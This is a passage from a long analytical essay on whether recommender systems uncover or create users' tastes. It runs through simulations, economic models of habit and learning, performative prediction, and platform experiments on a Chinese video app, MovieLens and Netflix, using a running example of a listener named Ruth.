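Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead produced the most engagement and drove nearly all users to the same small part of the circle. What they now chose had no value by their original tastes. The recommender that looked only at the next choice pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. Under a random feed, tastes stayed spread out and drifted towards the other region.

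With the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead kept tastes much closer to both of the safe ones. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would probably notice it. The high sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recommender was trained to maximize it. The better evidence is that users' actual tastes, plotted over time, stayed closer to where they began.

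A real platform wouldn't know the true rules, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the work using only the network's predictions. Training still succeeded, with a true sum of 15.52 for the penalized recommender and 3.36 for the unpenalized one. But the network overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17. When that recommender was scored by the tastes users would have had after a random feed, the network's estimate was 1.48 and the true score was −1.83. The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly underestimated how far the unpenalized one had changed users' tastes.

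### The change that no one observes

The main objection is that a random feed doesn't show people's "natural" taste. A platform could give some real people a random feed and see how they changed, if they didn't leave, but that isn't the same as having no recommender. Without her service, Ruth would hear her friends' records and the radio, which are far from random. A random feed also exposes people to an enormous amount of novelty.

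In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, when a user's taste followed the mere exposure rule and a recommender picked items at random, it drifted to the middle of the space, where she had no strong preference for anything. If real people behaved like that, indifference would count as Ruth's natural state under the penalty, and her love of soul would count as something to correct.

Starting tastes have problems too, because Ruth may have used the service for years before the records begin, and its earlier choices would already have shaped her taste. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating a user's original taste from her later behaviour and then simulating her whole history with a different recommender, but this method relies even more heavily on the network.

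For the same reason, the method can't protect a taste that Ruth is discovering. If she had always liked jazz without knowing it, jazz should score 9 by both her starting taste and her current one, and the optimizer should choose it. In principle, then, the objective can distinguish discovering a taste from forming one. But the network infers tastes from choices, and at first Ruth chose as if jazz were worth 3. It would use 3 as her starting score for jazz, and the optimizer would keep her from music she had always liked. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that by "preferences" they mean whatever explains a person's behaviour at the moment, which may miss her long-term tastes. They also accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless changes.

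Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if someone develops an interest in politics on her own, a system that relies on an old model of her will keep showing her too little political content. They credit Carroll and colleagues with progress in distinguishing such changes from those a recommender causes, but think researchers still need to learn much more about how preferences change naturally.

### Later work and the choice of rule

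Later research has used more real data but has not settled this question. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) presents a method that learns from real records how users' preferences change over time. The method can follow, for example, a reader whose interest in children's books falls sharply. But as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* notes, it deals mainly with changes that have outside causes, such as events in a person's life, rather than changes caused by the recommendations.

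*The Diversity Paradox revisited* starts its simulations from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The simulated users sometimes take a recommendation and otherwise choose for themselves, and the recommenders regularly retrain on the results. At the end of the simulations, users who had relied more on recommendations often seemed to consume a wider range of things. But when the researchers followed users over time, users' range shrank under every recommender and in both datasets, however often they took the recommendations.

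The users' choices narrowed because of habit and because the recommenders learned from that habit. Their tastes did not change, since these simulated users have no liking for jazz or soul that exposure could alter. When they choose for themselves, they consider a mixture of popular items, their own past favourites and a few unknown ones, and they pick according to popularity, rarity and chance. If Ruth's service found that she was playing a smaller range of music each month, that alone would not show that her taste had changed.

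The results of all these simulations depend on rules that the researchers chose. The users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation become more partisan when they see articles from the other side. Under the mere exposure rule, the same articles would draw them towards the other side, and the system's strategy would fail. Both rules have some experimental support. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* describes a third rule from research on opinions, biased assimilation, in which people mainly take up ideas close to those they already hold. Such a listener might move from soul to soul jazz but ignore free jazz.

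Curmei and colleagues similarly criticize Carroll and colleagues for borrowing their rule from economics without discussing whether it describes people who use recommenders. They also reject some earlier models because repeated recommendations in those models make a person's interest in a topic grow without limit, which doesn't happen in real people.

Simulations could still help to show whether a recommender's records can distinguish acquired tastes from discovered ones, a question these studies leave out. Researchers could simulate one group of users who acquire a taste for jazz and another who, as in the model by Della Lena and colleagues, have always had it and only need to find out. They could then run the same recommender on both groups and compare the records. With the points in Ruth's example, nothing in the records would distinguish the groups. If the service stopped playing jazz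 for a month, a difference might appear, provided that acquired tastes fade faster than discovered ones. The researchers would have to test that assumption on real people.

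## Choice records: what they cannot show, and which tests could

A service asks Ruth to rate a jazz track out of 10. Her rating starts at 4 and moves a quarter of the way to 8 each time she plays the track, so the service records 4, 5, 5.75 and 6.31. Perhaps her taste is moving towards the track:

new taste = old taste + ¼ × (8 − old taste)

This is the mere exposure rule with γ at 0.25. But perhaps the track has always been worth 8 to her, and she is correcting a mistaken belief about it:

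new estimate = old estimate + ¼ × (pleasure felt − pleasure expected)

If she feels a pleasure of 8 at every play, the second formula gives the same four numbers as the first. The ratings will match however long the record gets, and so will any choices she bases on them.

The size of the steps is a weak clue. Someone who learns by averaging her experiences gives each new one less weight as they accumulate. If Ruth's first guess of 4 counts for as much as three plays, the first play gets a weight of a quarter, the next a fifth and the next a sixth, and her ratings go 4, 5, 5.6, 6. After ten plays she is at 7.1, whereas a constant weight of a quarter would have taken her to 7.8. Real ratings are usually too noisy to show a gap like that. Moreover, a learner who suspects that her taste is changing would keep giving recent plays a high weight, and the effect of exposure may weaken with repetition,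 as it did in Zajonc's experiments. Both shrinking and steady steps are therefore consistent with either account.

### How a provider can steer discovery

The learner in Della Lena and colleagues' model has fixed tastes and uses a more general version of the second formula. After each experience, she takes the difference between the pleasure she felt and the pleasure she expected, and divides it among the goods she knows. How she divides it depends on which goods she has had together.

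Suppose Ruth has spent one evening with soul, one with jazz and four with equal parts of both. Each is really worth 3 to her, but the soul evening was unusually good and the jazz evening unusually bad, so she estimates soul at 5 and jazz at 1. She then spends another evening with jazz alone and gets 3 instead of the 1 she expected. Under the model's least-squares rule, her estimate for jazz rises to about 1.7, and her estimate for soul falls to about 4.4, although she heard no soul. She learned fairly well from the mixed evenings what the two are worth together, so if jazz is better than she thought, soul is probably worse. In a log, this would look like her taste shifting from soul to jazz.

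Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the same effect with 680 films, treating each film as a bundle of actors and its box-office earnings as the audience's pleasure. When Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok*, the estimated value of Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and that of Samuel L. Jackson rose, though none of the three men counted as part of that film. The exercise shows how the arithmetic works and is not meant as evidence about audiences.

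A provider who knows Ruth's errors can make them worse, as well as halt her learning with evenings of equal parts jazz and soul. If he had replaced the second jazz evening with one that had slightly more jazz than soul, she would have enjoyed it a little more than she expected and credited both genres. Her estimate for soul, already too high, would then have risen further. With these numbers the rise is tiny, and it happens only if the evening has between 1 and 1.25 parts of jazz to each part of soul.

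Slowing her learning takes less knowledge, because the provider only has to repeat what dominates her history. Combinations that are rare in her history speed it up. The extra jazz evening reduced the variance of her estimate of the difference between soul and jazz from 2 to about 1.4 times the variance of the noise. Even a hundred more mixed evenings would have left it at 2. A recommender with a popularity bias, which favours goods that people already consume often and together, slows learning similarly without anyone intending it.

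Even the best schedule may take a long time. When a listener tries one genre at a time, and each equally often, her total squared error is the noise variance times n²/t, where n is the number of genres and t the number of experiences. With twice as many genres, she needs four times as many experiences to reach the same total error.

Whether a company would want to help Ruth discover her tastes may depend on its profit margins. In one version of the model, a monopolist charges her whatever she thinks a product is worth. Suppose she overrates soul, and jazz has the higher true profit margin. When future profits matter enough and experiences are informative enough, the company does best to preserve her mistake if the margin on soul at her inflated estimate is greater than the true margin on jazz, and to help her discover jazz if it is smaller. So a service could largely determine which of her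 tastes Ruth discovers without changing them.

### Skill as a third reading

Stigler and Becker would explain Ruth's record by her growing skill as a listener, which they call "consumption capital", rather than by a changed taste or a corrected belief.

Greater skill does not necessarily lead to more listening. Suppose a listener at first needs an hour for each unit of appreciation and gets ten units a week. Once she has some skill, she needs only half an hour per unit. If needing less time leads her to want thirty units a week, she will listen for 15 hours instead of 10. If she wants only fifteen units, she will listen for 7.5 hours. Her appreciation rises in both cases, but her logged hours fall in the second.

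Listening hours can also rise while pleasure falls. Stigler and Becker describe heroin as the reverse of good music, because past use reduces the euphoria from a given amount. A user who badly wants to maintain that euphoria takes more heroin but still feels less. They suggest distinguishing beneficial from harmful addictions by raising the price, which should cut consumption a lot if the addiction is beneficial and only a little if it is harmful. A streaming service has no price per track, but it could make a genre slightly harder to reach and see who still looks for it.

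Their theory also predicts that education should increase what people gain from listening, and that listening should grow more among the young, who have more years in which to use the skill. Gene Callahan, in a 2001 essay for the Mises Institute, objects that Stigler and Becker eliminate changes in taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in capital. That seems a fair criticism of the claim that tastes never change. But skill remains a possible explanation, and a researcher can test it, because a skill should help Ruth get more from jazz she has never heard.

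*Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, presents consumption capital and theories of "learning by consuming" as explanations of how people cultivate a taste. It also reports an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly listened to popular music. Making music may have taught people to enjoy more genres, or helped them discover tastes they already had. Alternatively, people with wide tastes may be more likely to take up music.

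### Habit and lasting differences between people

Economists have worked on that last possibility for decades. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observed that people who have experienced something once are more likely to experience it again, and distinguished two explanations. In true state dependence, the experience changes what happens later. In spurious state dependence, people differ in some lasting, unmeasured way, and their past reflects that difference.

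He explained the problem with urns of red and black balls. Suppose each listener draws a ball from her own urn every day, plays jazz if it is red, and puts it back. If the urns have different mixtures that never change, a listener's past draws help predict her future ones, but only because they show which urn she has. If all the urns start the same and each red draw adds more red balls, her past draws change the odds of her future ones. In another version, someone regularly swaps some of the balls at random, whatever the listener drew. Her recent draws then predict her next ones better than her old draws do, but they still have no effect on what she draws next.

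Pooling many people's choice records makes stable differences between them look like habit. Suppose half of all listeners play jazz on 80% of days and the other half on 20%, and that what they played the day before doesn't affect these chances. Among everyone who played jazz yesterday, 68% play it today, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Playing jazz one day appears to double the chance of playing it the next, although it has no effect on any listener.

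Heckman's remedy was to follow people long enough to compare each person with herself. He applied a model of this kind to the employment of married women. Even after he allowed for unmeasured differences between the women, past work made later work more likely for those beyond their childbearing years, while the effect seemed weak for younger women. Methods that failed to account for these differences properly greatly overstated the effect of past work.

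But true state dependence covers any change in preferences, prices or constraints that results from the experience. If Ruth's early jazz plays make later ones more likely, she may have formed a taste, discovered one or gained a skill. Or the service may have started offering her more jazz, with no change in Ruth herself. Solving Heckman's problem would show that the first month affected her later listening, but not which of these explanations is right.

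Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested whether loyalty, learning or the effort of searching for alternatives explains why shoppers stick to brands. Their data fitted only loyalty. This is some evidence that past choices can change preferences, but it may be weak evidence about unfamiliar music, since most shoppers have less to discover about a familiar type of product than Ruth has about jazz.

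Estimates like these also depend on when the record begins. Most people made choices before the first entry, and researchers have to assume something about them. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts can distort the estimated effect of past choices by a factor of up to 2 or 2.5, even in fairly long records. Ruth's streaming account has the same problem if she grew up in a house full of jazz records, because it doesn't include that earlier listening.

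A company that only needs to predict what people will choose doesn't have to know whether it serves their tastes or creates them. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the viewing of two million Netflix users. They say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating habit from lasting differences. Their model estimates a person's current preferences from the titles she has watched, and the estimate changes after each title, whether the title altered her taste or revealed it.

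Zielnicki and colleagues separated the effect of a recommendation on a single choice from the user's existing interest. They compared a Netflix user who gets a recommendation aimed at her with an average user who doesn't get it. The targeted user's greater existing interest in the title accounted for 51.3% of the difference in their chances of watching it. The lift that a recommendation gives with any user accounted for 6.8%, and the other 41.9% arose because recommendations work better on the people Netflix targets. The researchers also ran an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. Their model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results. So a platform can learn a good deal about how its recommendations affect today's choice, but these findings don't establish whether recommendations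 change what a person likes next year.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Khosrowi and Beck doubt that recommenders use genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare, and they discuss self-fulfilling prediction. Ruth's case illustrates the problem. The service predicts that she will play jazz, so it fills her feed with jazz. She plays some of it, and the prediction comes true. If a prediction of country music would have come true in the same way, we learn something about the feed from the jazz prediction's success, but very little about Ruth.

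Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) conjectures that every significant attempt to predict social behaviour is performative to some extent, and treats the strength of this effect as something to measure. That suggests a partial reply to Khosrowi and Beck. Feeds rarely control people completely, and when Ruth skips the country songs that the service expected her to play, the service learns something about her.

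In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when a record can reveal how much a prediction influenced the outcome. Suppose a service gives each listener a score based on her past behaviour, predicts that she will play twice that number of jazz tracks a week, and finds that she plays three times that number. Listeners might have played that much whatever the service predicted. Or they might play as many tracks as their score unprompted, plus one more for each play the service predicted, because a higher prediction puts more jazz in the feed. Both explanations fit every entry, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, because the prediction never varies independently of the score.

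Now suppose the service changes some predictions at random. Two listeners both have a score of 2, but the service acts on a prediction of 4 for one and 6 for the other. If predictions have no influence, both will play six tracks. If each predicted play adds one, they will play six and eight. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such randomness makes the influence measurable, provided the service records its predictions along with what people did. Under some conditions, a record can be enough without deliberate randomization. For example, if the service sorts predictions into a few coarse levels, two nearly identical listeners can fall on either side of a cut-off and get different feeds. Mendler-Dünner and co-authors have since developed statistical tests for performative effects, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction*, which also describes a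 way to identify such effects in a model of a digital platform.

So the objection applies to the ordinary logs of a recommender that always acts on its best guess, but a recommender could collect better logs. Even then, the method has two limitations. It assumes that predictions don't change the characteristics they are based on, but a listener's history changes with every play. It also measures how predictions affect what people do, while Khosrowi and Beck ask about welfare. A service could know exactly how many jazz plays its predictions caused without knowing whether Ruth enjoyed them.

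### Five tests

To separate discovery from formation, someone has to change what Ruth hears or knows, or ask her how much she enjoys what she hears as well as count her plays. The table shows the result that the simplest form of each account predicts.

| Test | Exposure revealed the taste | Exposure formed the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Random novelty doses, then equal free access | Larger doses sort people, some towards jazz and some away from it | Larger doses raise liking for jazz in general |
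| Accurate information without the music | Choices change before she hears anything | Choices change little until she hears it |
| Repeated good and poor items | Liking rises for the good and falls for the poor | Liking rises for both |
| Withdrawal | Liking stays | Liking may fade |
| Pleasure at first and later plays | High from the first play, while expectations catch up | Low at first, then rising |

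**Randomized exposure.** A service could give randomly chosen listeners no jazz, ten jazz tracks or forty over a month, then offer everyone the same music and see what they choose. Keeping that offer the same takes care, because a temporary boost can go on affecting the feed, as *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains. A system that rarely shows someone a category gets little evidence of whether she likes it. The boost supplies that evidence, and the system uses it to change her later feed. An experimenter who overlooked this might conclude that a listener had developed a new taste when the service had only become better at guessing what she already liked. To avoid this mistake, the service could keep the month's data out of the recommender or show all the groups one fixed selection.

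The averages can also mislead. If most people underrate jazz before they try it, discovery will raise the average just as formation would. The gap between listeners who were given jazz and those who weren't might even last, because a listener who got none and wrongly expects to dislike it may never use her free access. A more informative test is whether larger doses of jazz push listeners apart or move nearly all of them the same way. A pause before the final measurement would give people who are merely tired of jazz time to recover.

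**Information without exposure.** The service could truthfully tell some listeners how much people with similar histories came to enjoy a track, without playing it. If a wrong belief held Ruth back, this information should have part of the effect of hearing the music. The MovieLens experiment in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* asked people what they believed about films they had not seen, to separate information from exposure. A null result would be hard to interpret, since words convey music badly and Ruth may not trust the service. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because being told that a track is wonderful might make her enjoy it more. A useful variation would be a lesson in how to follow a bebop solo. If the lesson raised her enjoyment of tracks she had never heard, that would favour skill as the explanation.

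**Good and poor items.** The experiment with Kinkade's paintings followed this plan with one bad painter. A music service could use dozens of good tracks and dozens of poor ones, matched for complexity and for how much people liked them at first, so that boredom with simple music would be less likely to be mistaken for good judgement. The service would still have to decide which tracks are poor. Experienced jazz listeners could rate them without knowing who was playing, but exposure may have formed their tastes too, and Ruth might sincerely enjoy something they dismiss.

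**Withdrawal.** Taking jazz out of Ruth's feed for three months would show whether her liking depends on a steady supply. This is probably the weakest of the five tests for telling discovery from formation, because a formed taste can last and a person can forget what she discovered. Skill may also fade without practice. If she had heard too much jazz, a break could make her like it more, and she could still play it elsewhere. Withdrawal can, however, show that an apparent new taste was only a passing effect.

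**Pleasure at first and later plays.** This test can distinguish between the two readings of Ruth's ratings. The service asks her before each play how much she expects to enjoy the track, and afterwards how much she did. If she is correcting a belief, she expects 4 the first time but feels 8, and her expectations then rise through 5 and 5.75 while her pleasure stays near 8. If her taste is changing, both start near 4 and rise together. Her plays alone can't show the difference, because she chooses tracks by how much she expects to enjoy them.

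Ruth's ratings may not match her pleasure exactly. Someone who has just said "4" may be reluctant to say "8" three minutes later, so the service could ask some listeners only beforehand and others only afterwards. Asking after every play can also flatten the ratings, as it may have done in some of the laboratory studies. If her pleasure does rise, that counts against simple discovery, but she may have formed a taste, learned to follow the music, come to expect its harmonies or lost an initial wariness. Ratings of jazz tracks she hasn't heard would help narrow down the explanation, since an effect of repetition alone should be weaker for those tracks.

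### What a service could test on itself

A company that runs a recommender can already do most of what these tests need. It can randomize doses, hold a genre back, show a description without a track and record every prediction. Many outside researchers can do none of this without the company's help, though they can recruit listeners and send them music directly. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that fully random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16%, but a company could lose much less by randomizing a small part of the feed for a small share of users.

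For these tests, the service would also have to keep records that it may now throw away: dated answers about expected and felt pleasure, what it had predicted, and what else it could have shown. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* had only the current version of each news reader's stated interests, without the dates of any changes, so the audit could not show whether a reader's interests had changed before or after her clicks.

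A service could run the tests that use random doses, good and poor items, and withdrawal almost automatically, but if it counted only plays, they would measure only behaviour. The pleasure test depends on people answering questions, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Asking these questions also does nothing to improve the score of a recommender judged on listening time, so its engineers would have to want the answers for some other reason.

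## Randomised experiments on large platforms

Platforms routinely run randomized experiments, usually to find out whether a change to the feed raises engagement. Like the laboratory experiments, these can establish causes, which an ordinary log of Ruth's listening can't. They also include enough people to detect effects far too small to find in a laboratory.

Several explanations remain even so. Suppose Ruth's service usually offers her 10 jazz tracks a week and she plays 2 of them. After a change, it offers 20 and she plays 4. She is playing twice as much jazz, but still only a fifth of what the service offers, so the larger offer accounts for the whole increase. If the service had gone on offering 10 and she had played 4, she might have come to like jazz more, or the service might have found better jazz. It therefore helps to split her plays into two parts:

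plays = items served × conversion rate

The conversion rate is the share of served items that a person plays. Researchers studying a Chinese video platform used the split between items served and items played to argue that a tiny change to the feed had uncovered tastes the platform had been missing.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The campaign was meant to promote healthier habits, but it also served as an experiment, which Luo, Yao and Zhang analyse in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

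Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the ranking scores of the reminder clips for a random 10% of users. It stopped doing so once one clip had appeared in the user's feed. An average feed contains about 400 videos a day, so over the eight-day campaign the platform deliberately changed at most one video in about 3,200.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the users with the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time on it overall. The boost didn't apply to live broadcasts, and they watched no more of those than the other users did.

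Only about 18.5% of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group, who could still get a clip in the ordinary way. If the campaign affected only the people who saw a clip because of the boost, the extra 16.2% of the boosted group account for the whole difference in late-night use, and their use must have risen by about 93%. One short clip seems unlikely to have done that by itself. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2%. That may be chance, or the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people.

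The effect also outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Overall use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The campaign must therefore have changed the feed, the users or both. These figures may understate the effect, because the recommender learns from everyone's data together, and some of what it learned from the boosted group would also have changed the comparison group's feeds.

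### What the platform served and what users played

Luo and colleagues think the platform rarely showed some users celebrity content and so underestimated how much they liked it. In their model, changing the recommendations has a cost, so the platform ignores small changes in its estimates.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a user would be happiest with celebrities in 6% of her feed. The platform estimates 2% and changes her feed only if that estimate moves by more than one percentage point. In an ordinary week, the few celebrity videos she sees move the estimate a tenth of the way to the truth, to 2.4%, and her feed stays the same. In the campaign week, her responses move the estimate halfway, to 4%, and her feed changes. The new feed suits her better, so she keeps watching more after the reminders stop. On this account, the platform discovered a taste she already had.

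If that is right, the campaign should have increased the share of the feed made up of celebrity content and other content that celebrity fans tend to see. Luo and colleagues sorted the videos into 38 categories. They measured how close each category was to celebrity entertainment by how typical it had been, before the experiment, of the feeds of users with a strong interest in celebrities. The closer a category was, the more its share of the boosted group's feed grew. A trend this steep would occur by chance about once in 2,500 attempts.

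Conversion also rose, but the rise didn't clearly vary with closeness to celebrity content. The slope for conversion was about a fifth as steep, and chance would produce one like it 23% of the time. The table shows how a few categories changed over the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with the other group.

| Category | Usual share of feed | Change in share served | Change in conversion rate |
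|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.89% | +1.35% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.45% | +0.94% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.58% | +0.84% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.00% | +0.26% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.41% | +0.57% |

The changes are relative, so games went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%.

Luo and colleagues use the two slopes to argue that the clips didn't work as advertising for celebrities. Advertising should have made people keener on celebrity content and similar videos, so conversion should have risen most in those categories. They conclude that the platform had mainly learned to serve a better mix of categories and to pick better videos within each one. They don't test whether the two slopes differ, and finding one clear slope and one unclear one doesn't show that they do. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that they probably do.

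### Whether the platform found a taste

This evidence doesn't show that the users had the taste before the campaign. The model assumes they did, by giving each user a fixed preference that the platform gradually learns. If the campaign instead gave some users a new taste for games, they would play more of the games videos they saw, the platform would raise its estimate, and games would still take up more of the feed.

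The rise in conversion is also ambiguous. During the campaign, it rose in 36 of the 38 categories. Music's share of the feed fell, but users played a larger proportion of the music videos that remained. The platform may have found music that suited them better, or it may have cut the least popular music videos, which would raise the proportion played without any better understanding of users' tastes. Users may also have felt more like watching videos of every kind. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more in general, though they would expect that to increase live viewing too.

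If exposure forms tastes, conversion should have risen most for the categories that the platform showed more. The published figures tend to support this. In the six categories whose share of the feed grew most over the eight weeks after the campaign, conversion rose by an average of 1.05%. In the six whose share shrank most, it rose by 0.41%. But the platform may have shown more of those categories because people were already more inclined to play them, so this comparison can't establish whether exposure formed their tastes either.

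Some details fit poorly with the idea that users had a hidden demand for celebrity content. The share of celebrity entertainment grew much less than that of games or anime. Luo and colleagues also expected celebrity recommendations to increase most for users who had previously received a moderate amount, since the platform had the most left to learn about them. When they divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting, the increases were 1.1% and 1.7% in the second and third groups and smaller in the others. This matches the prediction, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

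A later bedtime might explain some of the results. The platform factors the time of day into its video scores. If people prefer games at 3 a.m. and news at noon, someone who starts staying up later will get more games and less news, even if the platform's model of her tastes hasn't changed. A week of late nights could also shift her sleep, which would keep her late-night use high after the campaign. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat people's old viewing patterns, but a habit of staying up would create a new pattern. They could test the bedtime explanation by comparing what the two groups saw at the same hour.

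It is also doubtful that more viewing means a better match with people's tastes. In the model, people watch more when the feed suits them better, so Luo and colleagues treat engagement as a sign of preference. Yet these people were awake in the middle of the night and had just seen a reminder to go to bed. Some may have been glad to find something good to watch, and others may have regretted it in the morning. The experiment did not measure their sleep or well-being. Luo and colleagues leave the effect on users' welfare open and recommend adding surveys. They also suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to look for hidden preferences, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to use the app less.

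### Asking people about films they haven't seen

Experimenters can learn more about discovery by asking people, before they choose, what they expect. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Guy Aridor and colleagues describe doing this in 2021 on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them.

For each user, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They then went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to a recommendation set, one to a survey-only set and one to a control set, so that the sets were equally promising. Only films from the recommendation set could appear in the site's list of eight "top picks". A regular survey covered films from the recommendation and survey-only sets. Films in the control set appeared in neither the list nor the survey.

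The survey showed the titles and posters of ten films. If a user hadn't seen a film, she gave the rating she expected to give it and said how certain she was. This made her think about the film without revealing the site's prediction. The difference between the survey-only films and the control films therefore measures the effect of bringing a film to her attention, and the difference between the recommended films and the survey-only films measures what a recommendation adds.

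The researchers invited 4,572 users and analysed the 1,006 who answered at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. Over about six months, these users watched 1.2% of the control films, about 1.4% of the survey-only films and about 3.2% of the recommended films. So the survey added 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation added another 1.8. These figures exclude groups of three films in which none had appeared in the survey or the recommendations.

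That split depends on how the researchers counted viewings. When they counted every new rating as a viewing, the survey added 1.1 points and a recommendation added another 1.3. But the survey asked people to rate any listed film they had already seen, so this measure probably includes some old viewings. The stricter measure, which also used the dates people gave, is more believable.

Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work largely by changing what people believe. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to enjoy and felt sure about. Each extra point of expected rating, on a scale up to five, was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of watching. Moving from the least to the most uncertainty was associated with a decrease of about three points. Recommendations also led people to look for information, raising the chance that a user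 opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Including a film in the survey made no difference to that chance.

The measured changes in belief were tiny, however. On average, a recommendation neither made users more certain about a film nor brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction, though it did both for films they had been very unsure about. If a user was as uncertain as possible, it moved her expected rating about 0.05 points closer to the prediction. Even if that change was upward, it would raise her chance of watching the film by only about 0.05 percentage points, and the fall in her uncertainty would add about the same again. Together, the two effects would add about 0.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.8 that recommendations actually added.

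Larger changes in belief may be missing from the data. The researchers could compare a user's expectations before and after a recommendation only if she still hadn't watched the film, so the comparison left out users whom the recommendation had persuaded to watch it. Prominence could also explain some of the gap, because recommended films appeared on the home page as well as in the survey, so users saw them more often and could click through to a trailer.

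The experiment still gives some support to discovery. A film can't change a person's taste before she watches it. If she chooses it because the site predicts that she'll like it, she is acting on information about how well it suits her current taste. Users who felt less certain also made larger errors when they predicted their own ratings, so they had something to learn. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, report that beliefs drove choices particularly among less experienced users. Discovery would predict this, because people who have seen fewer films know less about which ones they enjoy. "Less experienced" is relative here, since the researchers invited only people with more than 100 ratings.

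Users were also more certain about films that resembled ones they had watched. There was no detectable effect for films that resembled ones the site had merely recommended. That would make sense if people learn about their tastes mainly by watching, as the listener in Della Lena and colleagues' model learns from what she consumes. This is only an association, though, and people may choose to watch the kinds of film they already know well.

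This shows that a platform can ask people about their expectations during ordinary use, as a test comparing expected and felt pleasure requires. It doesn't show whether watching the films later changed anyone's taste. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) has since presented a method for collecting people's beliefs about things they haven't tried.

### How prominence changes choices on Netflix

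A platform can also affect what people choose just by where it puts things. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States. Its home page shows one title across the full width of the screen and arranges many others in rows. Users engage mostly with the first five titles in each of the first five rows. In the model that Zielnicki and colleagues fitted to Netflix viewing, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal:

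appeal of a title = match with the user's current taste + bonus if recommended

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that when Netflix recommends a title to an average user, the chance that the user watches it triples. For example, if Ruth has a 1% chance of watching a jazz documentary tonight when she has to find it herself, putting it near the top of her page raises the chance to 3%. If her chance returns to 1% after Netflix removes the recommendation, the documentary's prominence affected her choice without changing her taste.

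The model allows tastes to change, updating its estimate of them after each title. If Ruth watches the documentary, the model may predict that she will watch another one even without a recommendation, so a title's prominence can affect the model's later estimate of her taste. But the model learned from ordinary viewing, so, like ProRL's simulated users, it may exaggerate how much Ruth's taste changes when she watches something mainly because it was at the top of the page.

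Zielnicki and colleagues used their randomized experiment only to check the model's predictions. Using the model alone, they estimated that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix replaced its recommender with one based on popularity, and by 4% if it returned to matrix factorization, the collaborative-filtering method it had used ten years earlier. They avoid precise claims about the value to users, because more viewing could come from several mechanisms with different effects on users' welfare.

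In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported an experiment in which personalized recommendations on Spotify increased podcast listening but made each person's podcasts less varied. For Netflix, the model predicts that the two simpler recommenders would make viewing less varied than the current one does, so the effect evidently depends on which recommenders are compared. A change in variety needn't reflect a change in taste, as with the simulated users whose range shrank.

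### What a platform could add to its experiments

Random assignment on this scale gives good evidence that a change to the feed caused a change in behaviour. The platform could have tested whether tastes changed too by ending the sleep-reminder experiment with a few days in which everyone saw the same selection of videos at the same hours. With 100,000 people in each group, even a small difference between the groups in what they played should be detectable.

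The platform could have repeated this after six months or a year to see whether any difference lasted. Eight weeks is long for a platform experiment, but it is a short time in which to study a taste. To tell whether users had formed a taste or discovered one, the platform would also need other tests, such as varying the dose or comparing the pleasure users expected with the pleasure they felt.

Platforms would also have to ask people whether they enjoyed what they watched, and many people won't want to answer. On MovieLens, a site whose users rate films for their own benefit, only 22% of those invited ended up in the analysis, and 290 of the 1,452 who enrolled later opted out.

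## Studies that follow listeners for weeks

Academic researchers usually study far fewer listeners than the platforms do, but they can ask those listeners more questions. Some have sent people unfamiliar music for several weeks and asked what they thought of it, and a few have checked whether people kept listening afterwards.

### Moving a listener's profile

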